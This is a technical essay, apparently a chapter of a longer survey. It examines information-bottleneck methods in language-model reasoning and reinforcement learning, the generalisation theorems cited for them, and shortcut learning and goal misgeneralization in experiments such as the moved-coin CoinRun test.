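Some researchers try to apply an information bottleneck to language models, usually to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They reason that good reasoning should keep the information needed for the answer and drop incidental details of the question. *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (Lei, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) starts from an objective that trades off the information the reasoning contains about the question against the information it contains about the correct answer.

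Neither quantity is easy to compute for text, so they make two substitutions. They first assume that the overall distribution of reasoning, averaged over questions, doesn't change during training. Reasoning that depends less on the question must then be more random once the question is given, so they can reward entropy instead of measuring information. They also need the entropy of each token when the correct answer is known, which would mean generating many extra responses. They replace that calculation with the token's advantage. The final method adds

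α × Σ (advantage of the token) × (entropy of the model's choice at that point)

to the objective and changes one line of code. The weight α was 0.005.

At this point the method retains little of the information bottleneck. A model can raise its entropy by varying its wording at random, without reducing how much its reasoning reveals about the question. The method assumes an unchanging distribution, which would rule this out, but nothing in training enforces that assumption. For tokens with a negative advantage, the term also lowers entropy, which by the method's own logic ties the reasoning more closely to the question.

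Adding an information-bottleneck term improved scores somewhat when Lei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without a reference penalty. On 100 problems from three American mathematics competitions, the average rose from 31.5% to 33.7% with PPO and from 40.6% to 42.7% with DAPO, while an ordinary entropy bonus lowered it to 29.5% and 38.1%. These figures use the best checkpoint for each test. Averaging the ten best checkpoints gives gains of 2.7 and 1.6 points. They did not test outside mathematics, and they remark that overfitting is rarely a concern in this kind of training.

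Later work often borrows the bottleneck in a similarly loose way. *IIB-LPO* (2026) adopts the same assumption about the distribution of reasoning. *Think, Compress, Answer* (2026) trains an image-localization model to condense its reasoning into a short written cue before it answers. Another language model judges whether the cue is faithful and relevant, so the training never measures the information in it. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) uses the bottleneck only to analyse why models take shortcuts, and states that its formula isn't the training loss.

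### A prior that can't see the question

Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, come much closer to the real thing. They measure the reasoning against a prior, Q, that never sees the question. Q is a frozen language model that predicts each token of the reasoning from the tokens before it. The reward is

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + β Σ ln Q(token|earlier reasoning)

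A token adds almost nothing to the penalty if Q assigns it a high probability, and a lot if Q assigns it a low one. If a piece of reasoning has 5,000 tokens that average 1 nat each, the penalty is 0.25 at β = 0.00005, the milder of the two main settings. That is a quarter of the reward for a correct answer.

Because Q doesn't depend on the question, the average total penalty is an upper bound on the information that the reasoning holds about the question. A tighter bound would subtract the entropy of the model's reasoning for a given question, but the reward omits this term, so it also penalizes random variation in wording.

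The bound also applies only to the reasoning. A language model can use both the question and its reasoning when it writes the final answer, so Massoli and colleagues want the reasoning to supply only what the question doesn't already provide. This makes sense for saving computation, but information from the question can still reach the answer without passing through the reasoning, just as the raw state can bypass the bottleneck in a VIB whose policy also receives it.

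They trained four small reasoning models on maths only and chose β using the training distribution. They then tested the models on other subjects, using GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training with the milder penalty.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | LiveCodeBench | Change in average length |
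|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 36.5 → 38.4 | 39.4 → 41.6 | 18.7 → 18.8 | −24% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 31.4 → 34.9 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 26.6 → 26.1 | 0% |
| DLER-1.5B | 40.9 → 39.4 | 41.7 → 41.8 | 17.9 → 18.2 | −3% |
| DLER-7B | 50.1 → 50.5 | 58.7 → 58.7 | 35.9 → 35.6 | −15% |

Compression did little harm outside maths, and for two of the models it saved a useful amount of computation. The evidence that it improved accuracy is weak. Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, and the models before compression had not received the extra reinforcement learning, so a gain could come from more training. Nemotron's 3.5-point gain on GPQA can't be due to shorter reasoning, because its responses there grew from 21,238 tokens to 22,558.

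A fairer comparison keeps the training the same and changes only the prior. If Q gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, the penalty is proportional to the response's length. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it is 11.9 nats per token. Massoli and colleagues trained two models this way and picked versions whose responses were about as long as those of the models trained with the language-model prior. The language-model prior gave average accuracies 1.6 to 3.9 points higher. The largest advantage was on GPQA, where one model was 6.6 points more accurate with the language-model prior and its responses were 24% shorter.

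The two priors also removed different kinds of text. The researchers counted phrases that tend to mark redundant reasoning and found 38.5% to 50% fewer per token with the language-model prior. This is slightly surprising, since repetition is easy to predict and so incurs little penalty under Q. The prior's quality also matters, because a weak prior spreads its probability almost evenly, which turns the penalty back into a length penalty.

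Well-designed length penalties also carry over from maths to other subjects. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, penalise a long response only if the model already solves the problem and has found a shorter solution. Training on maths alone shortened reasoning on a range of other tasks while performance held steady or improved. *ExpThink* (2026) compares each response with the shortest correct one found so far for the same problem. It reports higher accuracy with up to 77% fewer tokens, and gains on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Neither method penalises tokens according to their information, so this transfer is not in itself evidence for a bottleneck. Massoli's matched-length comparison is more direct evidence, but it covers only two 1.5-billion-parameter models.

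## What theory proves about compression and generalisation

An information penalty limits how much information a policy takes from each observation, while overfitting depends on how much the policy has learned about particular levels during training. Both are called information, and papers sometimes use a theorem about one to support a claim about the other.

A network's code can hold little information about each input even when its weights have memorised the training set. Suppose an agent sees 10,000 pictures, and for each one a coin toss decides whether running or jumping earns the reward. A large network can memorise all 10,000 answers, scoring 100% on those pictures and 50% on new ones. Its code only has to specify whether to run or jump, so it needs to hold at most 1 bit about each picture. But its weights hold at least 10,000 bits about the training set, one for each coin toss.

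An untrained network with random weights is the opposite case. Its code may hold thousands of bits about each picture, but its weights hold no information about the training set, and on average it does equally badly on training pictures and new ones.

Let D be the training set, W the trained weights, X an input and Z its code. I(D;W) is the information the weights contain about the training set, and I(X;Z) is the information the code contains about the input. A KL penalty on the code limits I(X;Z) and affects I(D;W) only indirectly, if at all.

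### What the weights retain

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, prove a bound on the generalisation gap, averaged over possible training sets. For a loss between 0 and 1, it is

average gap ≤ √(I(D;W) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples and the information is in nats. The examples have to be independent draws from one distribution, and the test examples have to come from the same distribution. The theorem doesn't restrict the type of network or the training algorithm.

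With 500 examples and 10 nats of information in the weights, the generalisation gap is at most 0.1. For the network that memorised coin tosses, 10,000 bits is 6,931 nats, so the bound is at least 0.59. The true gap is 0.5, so no valid bound could be small.

Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, bound the chance of a large gap in a single training run. If d is the information in the weights, in bits, and m is the number of examples, the chance that training error and true error differ by more than ε is less than

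(d + 1) / (2mε² − 1)

If training only chooses among 512 policies fixed in advance, d is at most 9 bits. With 10,000 examples, the chance of a gap above 0.1 is then below 5%.

Halving the chance of failure takes about twice as many examples, which is a lot by the standards of learning theory. Bassily and colleagues show that this dependence can't be improved in general. They construct a learner that reveals, on average, only a constant number of bits about its sample of m examples. It is usually right, but with probability at least 1 in m it picks a rule that fits the sample perfectly and is wrong on at least half of all cases. Mutual information is an average, so such a rare failure barely affects it.

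Xu and Raginsky also consider penalising I(D;W) directly. This leads to the Gibbs algorithm, which draws the weights at random, giving higher probability to those with a low training loss. Its formula is the same as that for the best policy under a KL penalty, with weights in place of actions. The penalties in the earlier chapters all apply to actions, codes or messages rather than to weights.

### What the code retains

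Theorems about I(X;Z) have had more problems. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010) bounded how far mutual information measured on a sample can be from its true value. Their bound shows how well the bottleneck's objective can be estimated, but *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) points out that it doesn't bound a network's test error.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues later proposed a bound on the gap itself, which would hold with probability 1 − δ:

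gap ≤ √((2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ)) / 2n)

The coin-toss network is a counterexample to the formula. With 1 bit in the code, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula puts the gap below 0.02, but the real gap is 0.5. The argument assumes the encoder was fixed before the data were collected, but here the encoder memorises the data. Kawaguchi and colleagues credit Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues with finding this flaw.

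*Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adapts the formula to robots that learn from demonstrations, and concludes that minimising the information between input and code improves generalisation. But minimising that information means training the encoder, and the formula doesn't cover that case.

Kawaguchi and colleagues prove two replacements. If the encoder is fixed independently of the training data, the gap is, with high probability, at most of the order of

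√((I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / n)

Here Y is the correct label, and I(X;Z|Y) is the information the code holds about the input beyond what it reveals about the label. In the earlier example of a 5-bit code for a 1-bit decision, this surplus is 4 bits. A code with no surplus can still predict perfectly, which would be impossible if I(X;Z) were zero.

If the encoder learns from the same data, the bound becomes

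√((I(X;Z|Y) + I(D;encoder) + 1) / n)

The new term is the information that the encoder's weights contain about the training set. For the coin-toss network, the first term is at most 1 bit and the second is at least 10,000 bits, so the bound no longer guarantees a small gap.

Both results assume independent examples, a bounded loss and a finite number of possible inputs. They also leave out factors needed to calculate a guarantee for a real network. The second result is still the best theoretical case for a bottleneck. It shows that compressing the code helps if the encoder doesn't memorise more in the process. The KL term measures only the compression, so a researcher who reports it alone hasn't checked whether the encoder memorised more.

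### Whether ordinary networks compress

A separate dispute concerns networks trained without any penalty. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that such networks first learn to fit their labels and then gradually compress their inputs, and that this compression explains why they generalise. Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that compression appeared with activation functions that flatten out at both ends but not with the widely used ReLU, and that networks could generalise without compressing. Chelombiev and colleagues then measured information differently and found some compression even without activation functions of that kind.

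Part of the trouble is measuring the information. A network without noise can keep every input distinct, and its code then holds infinite information about a continuous input. Researchers get a finite figure by sorting activations into bins or adding noise when they measure, so the figure depends on the bin size or the amount of noise. To account for this, Kawaguchi and colleagues add the rounding error from binning to their bound. Larger bins reduce the measured information but increase this error, so researchers can't improve the bound at will by choosing convenient bins.

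They also trained 540 image classifiers without an information penalty and tested how well several measures correlated with the generalisation gap. The correlation was 0.71 for the surplus information in the code and 0.29 for the information in the whole network's weights. Adding the surplus to the information in the encoder's weights, as the theorem suggests, raised the correlation to 0.85.

This is decent evidence that the measures track overfitting, but it doesn't show that reducing them would reduce overfitting. When the researchers trained networks with a bottleneck penalty in a smaller experiment, the information in the code became a worse predictor of the gap, so a measure can become less predictive once training optimises it.

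The dispute matters less for a VIB policy than for ordinary networks. The noise in a VIB is part of the network, so the code carries finite information about the input, and the penalty compresses the code whether or not ordinary training would.

### Training levels as examples

These theorems need independent examples, and the frames of a game aren't independent. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* solves this by treating each training level as one example. The paper calls each level an instance, meaning a fixed rule that determines what the agent will see and what reward it will receive for any sequence of actions. A CoinRun agent trained on 500 levels has a sample size of n = 500, even after hundreds of millions of frames.

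By treating levels as examples, the paper can use theorems from supervised learning to relate the gap in returns to the information the agent captures about its training levels. It also shows that an agent would capture this information because a representation that identifies the current level can allow a higher training return than one that holds only what is useful in every level. An agent that recognises the level can move fast because it knows the hazards in advance, while one new to the level has to be careful.

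An agent can identify a training level from its artwork or its layout, for example if only one level has two enemies before the first platform. Layout clues are difficult to remove when part of the state is hidden, because the agent needs its memory of past events to work out the state.

*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) offers a way to measure this recognition. For equally common training levels, the information that a code holds about the level is

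log₂(number of levels) + average of log₂ p(level|code)

A classifier trained to predict the level from the code gives an estimate of how much information the code contains about the level. The estimate is the entropy of the level plus the average base-2 log of the probability the classifier gives the correct level. With 500 equally likely levels, the entropy is about 9 bits. If the classifier always gives the correct level a probability of one quarter, the average log is −2, so the estimate is about 7 bits. By the data processing inequality, the actions can't contain more information about the level than the code does.

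A code that reveals a lot about the level is a warning sign of memorising, but a code that reveals little doesn't rule it out. For example, an encoder could memorise when to jump and store only that in a one-bit code. If every level needs jumps equally often, the code reveals nothing about the level.

### A guarantee for Robust Predictable Control

Eysenbach and colleagues offer a generalisation lemma for RPC, their method that penalises only information its model failed to predict. They assume that a random environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, each described by a random string of b bits. The lemma then says that the chance of a policy's return in one of these deterministic environments differing from its average return by more than ε is at most

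(C + 1) / (2bε² − 1)

where C is the policy's information budget for an episode, in bits. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, C = 9 and ε = 0.1. The bound is then 10/19, or 0.53, for b = 1,000, and 10/199, or 0.05, for b = 10,000. At b = 100 it is 10, which is useless for a probability. A budget of 9 bits is realistic, since RPC's HalfCheetah policy in the missing-observation test had about 10 bits per episode.

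The paper describes its proof as a direct application of the theorem by Bassily and colleagues. The formula is the same except for two invalid substitutions. It uses the length of the string, b, in place of the number of training examples, and the information read from observations, C, in place of the information that the learned policy holds about the training set.

The problem with b is that the bits of a string don't act like separate examples. Suppose the first bit decides whether the agent earns 1 or 0, regardless of its actions, and the other 9,999 bits only determine the background. The average return is 0.5, so the return in any one deterministic environment differs from the average by 0.5. A policy that reads nothing has C = 0, so the lemma gives at most a 0.5% chance of a deviation above 0.1, when in fact such a deviation is certain. Adding more background bits would lower that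 bound further, but the deviation would stay the same.

Taking b to be the number of training levels would fix this, because a training score is an average over levels, but the problem with C would remain. Telling 10,000 equally common levels apart takes only 13.3 bits. A policy could use them on the first frame to recognise the level and then replay a memorised run, and RPC would penalise those bits only once. For C = 13.3 and 10,000 levels, the formula gives a 7% chance of a deviation above 0.1, but this policy could do perfectly on all its training levels and fail on nearly all new ones.

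The original theorem accounts for memorisation because it measures the information in the weights, where the memorised runs are stored. A valid version for RPC would have to show that limiting the information a policy takes from observations also reduces the information its weights hold about the training levels. The lemma doesn't address this, so the evidence for RPC's robustness is experimental.

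### Demonstrators who can't see the task

Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, also applied a bottleneck, but to the people who supplied the training data. They studied behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to copy recorded demonstrations. They hid part of the task from the demonstrators, so the demonstrators had to search for a solution. The network trained on recordings that still contained the full observations, with an ordinary imitation loss and no KL penalty.

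In a maze game, human players guided a mouse to a piece of cheese. Players who saw only the mouse's immediate surroundings needed 51.6 steps on average, compared with 28.6 for players who saw the whole maze. The researchers trained networks on demonstrations from 100 mazes and tested them on new ones.

| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Total steps | Average score in new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
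| Full view | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Full view, more data | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

The second row shows that the extra steps in the longer demonstrations don't fully explain why they helped. The scores are averages over ten seeds, and the researchers chose the training settings by performance on the training mazes, which makes the comparison cleaner than most tests of information penalties. Blindfolding also improved results on new levels of a harder game with keys and locks.

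In the other experiment, a real robot arm had to insert pegs of ten shapes into matching holes. Demonstrators steered the arm while watching its camera feed, and software masked the shape of the hole for the blindfolded group. The researchers collected 400 demonstrations per training shape from each group, trained networks on two to five shapes and tested every shape 24 times. The networks that learned from blindfolded demonstrators did better on the unseen shapes for every number of training shapes.

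They also tried adding noise to the video as a blindfold that requires no knowledge of the task. The networks in this comparison trained only on the square and the star.

| What the demonstrator saw | Successful demonstrations | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Stronger noise | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
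| Strongest noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Masked hole | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Zisselman and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let T be the task and Z the demonstrator's internal representation, including anything they remember from earlier in the episode. Leaving out constants, the network's average shortfall from the best policy for each task is at most

RH × [demonstrator error + training error + √(I(T;Z) |A| ln(|A|/δ) / m) + ln(|Π|m/δ) / n]

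R is the highest possible return, H the number of steps in an episode, |A| the number of actions and |Π| the number of policies the network can represent. There are m training tasks with n demonstrations each. The third term is new. Reducing I(T;Z) to a quarter lowers this term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. A blindfold can increase the demonstrator's error, but that error may stay at zero if the demonstrator still succeeds and the reward doesn't depend on speed.

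The theorem explains less than readers might infer from the experiments. It assumes a finite set of actions, but the robot's actions are continuous. For the maze, with 100 tasks, four actions, δ = 0.05 and I(T;Z) = 1, the third term is 0.42. The formula multiplies this by an episode length of up to 500, giving a value of up to 210 on a scale where complete failure is 1.

The proof also seems to have a gap. It applies a theorem by Kawaguchi and colleagues for a fixed encoder, treating the demonstrator as the encoder. That theorem covers predictors that receive the input only through the encoder, but the cloned network sees the whole picture. Such a network could copy the demonstrator in every training maze and wander aimlessly in all others, and its training error would be zero however little the demonstrator had seen. The proof needs the further assumption that training doesn't produce a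 network like this.

The experiments are good evidence that behaviour which depends less on the details of a task can transfer better. InfoBot's agents, which followed walls and looked into each room, also support this. But the blindfold changed more than the information behind each action. Blindfolded demonstrators turned the peg through about 25% of a full circle on average, compared with 14% for the others, so their recordings covered more situations and probably more recoveries from mistakes. That would help explain why the networks also did better on shapes they had trained on. The researchers didn't measure I(T;Z), so the experiments can't show whether the improvement came from using less information about the task or from more varied demonstrations.

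It is also unclear whether a KL penalty would lead to the same behaviour. Blindfolded people still had to finish the task, and in the games the researchers kept only successful demonstrations. A penalised policy can instead reduce its penalty by doing what works in the most common tasks and failing in the rest.

### What a code has to keep

Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, ask how much an agent needs to know about a hidden context, such as the load a robot carries. An encoder reads the first few steps, O, and turns them into a code, Z. They define two requirements for the code:

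- It is observation sufficient if I(context;Z) = I(context;O), which is the earlier definition of a sufficient code with the context as Y.
- It is control sufficient if some policy that reads the state and Z earns as much on average as the best policy that knows the context.

Control sufficiency can require much less information. If one way of balancing works for every pole in training, a code can omit the pole's length and still be control sufficient. Lu's CartPole agent, which couldn't observe the pole's length but still balanced very different poles, seems close to this case.

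One of their results overstates the harm from compression. According to this result, if the code loses ε bits about which of N contexts the agent is in, the chance of guessing the context wrongly rises by at least ε/log₂ N. Suppose there are two contexts, the observations identify them perfectly, and guesses based on the code are wrong 11% of the time. The code has lost half a bit, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 50%. The proof uses a lower bound on the information where it needs an upper bound.

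The definitions don't depend on this lemma. Gu and colleagues use them to design BCPO, which adds a variational bottleneck for the context to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. They report that BCPO matches or beats other methods with less training data and keeps its performance far outside the training range. Their definition of control sufficiency doesn't predict that performance outside the range, because it averages return over the training contexts. A code that omits pole length without reducing return on the training poles may lack information the agent needs for a much longer pole.

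A 2025 workshop paper, *A Theoretical Analysis of Information Bottlenecks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, compares the action distributions, dynamics and rewards of two tasks to measure how similar they are before any encoder exists. A second measure, Latent-Action Divergence, compares the action distributions after the encoder has compressed the observations, to check whether the code preserves behaviour that can transfer. The paper also bounds the generalisation error by the excess information in the code, which is the information that doesn't help predict the policy's actions. This excess resembles the surplus I(X;Z|Y), with actions as labels.

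The similarity measure may be the more useful contribution, because a bottleneck can't make one policy suit two tasks that need different actions in situations that look the same. The paper suggests ways to test its ideas but is purely theoretical.

### Outside the training distribution

The bounds on the generalisation gap compare training examples with new draws from the same distribution. *Promoting Generalization for Exact Solvers via Adversarial Instance Augmentation* (2023), which is about learned decisions inside optimisation software, shows what a different test distribution adds. If L is the average loss, π the trained policy and π* the policy it is compared with, then

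L_test(π) − L_test(π*) ≤ [L_test(π) − L_train(π)] + [L_train(π) − L_sample(π)] + [L_sample(π*) − L_train(π*)] + [L_train(π*) − L_test(π*)]

L_sample is the loss on the training examples, and L_train is the loss over the whole distribution they came from. The two middle brackets are sampling errors, which shrink as the number of examples grows. The first and last measure the effect of the change in distribution, and more training levels of the same kind don't necessarily reduce them. The agent trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels should have had almost no sampling error, but it still often missed the moved coin.

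Compression could reduce the effect of a change between training and test if the policy receives only the compressed code. Discarding information can't increase the KL divergence between the test and training distributions, and the same principle applies to the inputs hidden from Salter's default policies. If the test levels differ only in their artwork, the divergence between the images is infinite because the test images never occurred in training. With a code that ignores artwork, the divergence would be zero, and the policy would receive the same distribution of inputs as in training.

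Turning this into a claim about performance requires two assumptions. The first is that the encoder gives unfamiliar inputs the right codes, although it learned to compress only familiar ones. This assumption failed for Zhu's simulated robots when new videos appeared in the background. The second is that the best action for each code stays the same, which it doesn't when the coin moves. Testing on levels from the original distribution can't confirm either assumption, because both are about situations that the distribution doesn't produce.

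## When the simplest policy relies on the wrong feature

An information penalty may do worse than fail to prevent a shortcut: it may make one more likely. The argument rests on three premises:

- The penalty depends on how many bits the policy uses in training, not on whether those bits will matter later.
- Some shortcut earns as much training reward as the intended behaviour and uses fewer bits.
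- Training finds the policy with the highest return after the penalty.

If all three premises hold, the trained policy uses the shortcut. The claim about counting bits is true by definition. *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting*, a 2019 paper on classifiers, concludes from it that compression can't remove misleading features that correlate with the label. Whether the other two premises hold depends on the task and the training algorithm.

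The rewards don't have to be exactly equal. If the intended behaviour earns ΔR more in training and uses ΔI more information, the shortcut wins whenever

β ΔI > ΔR

When ΔR is zero, any β above zero is enough, so choosing a small β is no protection.

### One bit for the coin

In a simplified CoinRun, the character starts in the middle of a flat level with the coin at one end, and reaching the coin earns a reward of 1. If the coin is equally likely to be at either end, "go to the coin" uses one bit of information about the coin's position, while "always go right" uses none and earns half as much on average. If the coin is always on the right in training, both policies earn 1.

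Whether the penalty favours going right depends on where it applies. When the coin is always on the right, going right and going to the coin produce the same actions in training, so I(S;A) is zero for both policies. Going to the coin requires one bit of information about the coin's side only when the side varies. A penalty on I(S;A) therefore favours neither policy in training, and something else determines which one the agent learns.

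A penalty on the code can favour the shortcut. Suppose the coin is on screen in one frame out of ten. A code that records whether the coin is visible holds 0.469 bits per frame, and a policy that always goes right can avoid the penalty on those bits.

If the coin is on the left in 1% of training levels, going to it uses 0.056 nats and earns 0.01 more than always going right. Under the earlier formula for rare states, the best policy for an agent that makes a single decision ignores the coin once β exceeds 1/ln 99, or about 0.22. If the agent needs 100 steps to reach the coin and is penalized at every step, the threshold falls to about 0.002. That is still 20 times the β that worked best for Igl's CoinRun agents, although differences in reward scale make the comparison rough. A few counterexamples in training can therefore be enough for the best policy to follow the coin despite a weak penalty.

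### When the shortcut costs more

By contrast, the penalty helps when an agent memorises backgrounds, because the artwork is useless on new levels. Suppose an agent that recognises each of 500 training levels by its artwork solves them all, while an agent that only reacts to obstacles solves 90%. As before, keeping the level's identity in the code for 100 frames takes about 900 bits, or 620 nats. Memorising adds only 0.1 to the reward, so it stops being worthwhile once β exceeds about 0.00016.

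The protection is weaker if the encoder does the memorising itself, or under RPC, which charges for the artwork mainly once.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, analyse both cases for classifiers. They assume that a network picks the rule with the smallest value of

bits to describe the rule + N × (average excess bits per label)

where N is the number of training examples and the excess measures how much worse the rule predicts than the true probabilities do. Suppose three rules are available:

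| Rule | Bits to describe it | Excess bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.3 |
| Reliable feature | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Memorised details | 10,000 | 0 |

The learner uses the simple shortcut below 4,500 examples, the reliable feature between 4,500 and 90,000, and memorised details above that, so adding data first helps and then hurts.

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. Each image also had a small watermark, which was useful only to a network that had memorised many such patterns. The features the networks relied on changed with the amount of data, as the theory predicted.

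These bits describe a rule, whereas an information penalty counts the bits a network takes from each input. As in the coin-toss example, a network could memorise every watermark and still need only one bit per image for its answer. The experiment therefore supports the idea that networks prefer simple rules, but it doesn't show that a KL penalty would stop them from using watermarks.

### Moving the coin

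The moved-coin experiments test this kind of failure directly. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agents learned to go right even though the training included a small entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards uniform behaviour.

The agents did take the coin into account to some extent, since they missed it less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have. To find out what they were pursuing, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

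The critic instead gave its highest values to positions near the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. Training a critic like this does not push the encoder to retain information about the coin, even in methods like IBAC, where the critic also takes the encoder's code as input.

Small changes to the training levels helped a great deal. When 2% of them had a randomly placed coin, agents missed the coin much less often in the test, and larger shares helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. Mazes required larger changes. An agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner ran to that corner wherever the cheese was, and it kept relying on location until the cheese had varied over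 quite a large area in training.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They assume that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training can stop at any policy within ε of the best average return. If at most a fraction ε of training levels distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, some policy that pursues the wrong goal is within that margin. An information penalty makes the problem worse because it becomes worthwhile to give up as much as βΔI of return to save ΔI of information. The policy that pursues the wrong goal can then have the highest score, when without the penalty it might only have been close enough to the best for training to stop there.

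No published experiment appears to have tested whether an information penalty helps when the coin is moved. Later work has tried other remedies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues train on levels chosen to expose the policy's largest shortfalls, and *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) lets the agent ask for help.

The 2023 paper *CoinRun* describes an agent that collected the moved coin in 71.70% of levels, 12.6 percentage points more than the standard agent. The agent used images from 50 of the new levels to form two hypotheses about the reward, and a person chose between them. It then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels using its own estimate of the reward, so this isn't a zero-shot result. The person's choice supplied one bit of information that the training levels didn't contain, so compression couldn't have recovered it.

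### Shortcuts that cost the same

The shortcut often uses as many bits as the intended behaviour. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for Python. In one run, every factual question began with a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. Adding the tag to school maths problems raised the share on which the model searched the web from 0.9% to 40.1%.

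In training, "search if the question is factual" and "search if there is a tag" lead to the same choices and use one bit each, so a penalty on actions is the same for both. The tag's associations mattered far more. Tags associated with programming, attached to the same factual questions, raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. The remedy that worked was specific to the mistake. Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary, and the tag's effect on the maths problems disappeared.

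Two maze experiments also suggest that counting bits is a poor way to predict which feature an agent will follow. Langosco's group trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained over 100 agents on objects with a fixed colour and shape and found that shape usually mattered more. Colour and shape were equally reliable in training, so the preference must have come from the network, the images or the training process. Brown and Young also found that goals learned in an early stage of training persisted after a later stage with a different goal. A penalty that starts near zero and rises may therefore take effect only after the agent has settled on a shortcut.

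An agent's own routine can create shortcuts too, as *Bad Habits* (2023) shows. Suppose an agent always collects a key on its way to a door. Its position then implies that it has the key, so checking for the key lengthens the code without increasing the reward. If someone places the agent at the door without the key, it will fail, even though the maze is unchanged. *Breaking Habits* (2025) treats coping with such departures from the usual route as a special case of out-of-distribution generalisation.

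### Adding an invariance constraint

Researchers who study invariance have a partial answer. They collect data from several training environments and look for a representation on which a single predictor is best in every environment. A shortcut whose reliability varies between environments fails this test. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, add a bottleneck by choosing, among the accurate predictors that pass the test, the one whose output has the lowest entropy.

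Their examples show why each part is needed. Suppose a label always equals a reliable feature, and an unreliable feature agrees with it 90% of the time. Encoding both features takes 1.47 bits, while encoding only the reliable one takes 1 bit and still predicts the label perfectly, so the bottleneck drops the unreliable feature. Invariance alone would not exclude it, because a classifier can give the unreliable feature some weight and still make no mistakes in any training environment.

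Suppose the label depends on whether two reliable features differ, but random errors flip it 25% of the time. A shortcut feature copies the final label with an error rate of 10% in one training environment and 20% in another. The shortcut takes 1 bit to store and the two reliable features take 2, so the bottleneck favors the shortcut. An encoder could store only whether the reliable features differ, which also takes 1 bit, but the shortcut would still predict the label better. Requiring invariance rules out the shortcut because its error rate changes between environments.

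A problem can contain both kinds of unreliable feature, and then neither method is enough alone. Ahuja and colleagues prove the following for linear models:

| Method | Classification, where the reliable features contain everything the input reveals about the label | Regression, where the unreliable features add information about the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Fails | Fails |
| Bottleneck only | Works | Fails |
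| Invariance only | Fails | Works |
| Both | Works | Works |

The classification result requires that the classes be clearly separated and that the reliable features stay within the range of values seen in training. Without that restriction on range, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success. The unreliable features must also contain some independent noise in training, so they aren't an exact copy of the reliable ones. The regression result requires more than 2d sufficiently varied training environments, where d is the number of input dimensions.

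The combination of bottleneck and invariance penalties was less dependable in practice. On one classification test where it should work in theory, its error rate was 0% with three training environments but 43% with six, where the bottleneck alone had 2%. The software penalises the variance of the output as a substitute for its entropy, and whoever trains the model has to balance that penalty against the one for invariance.

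These guarantees do not cover the moved coin. When every training level has the coin at the end, the coin's position and the end of the level always coincide. Both are equally reliable in every training environment, so an invariance constraint cannot distinguish them. Moving the coin in some training levels would make that possible, but Langosco's agents improved greatly with the coin moved in 2% of levels and no constraint.

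Other researchers have used parts of the idea. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) and *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) add a penalty on I(Y;D|Z), the information the environment D gives about the label Y once the code Z is known. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) applies invariance to policies and reports better generalisation in grid worlds and in a task where a robot opens doors with varying physical properties. Ahuja's theorems don't automatically extend to policies, since they assume a predictor that doesn't influence its inputs.

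### Uncertainty about new levels

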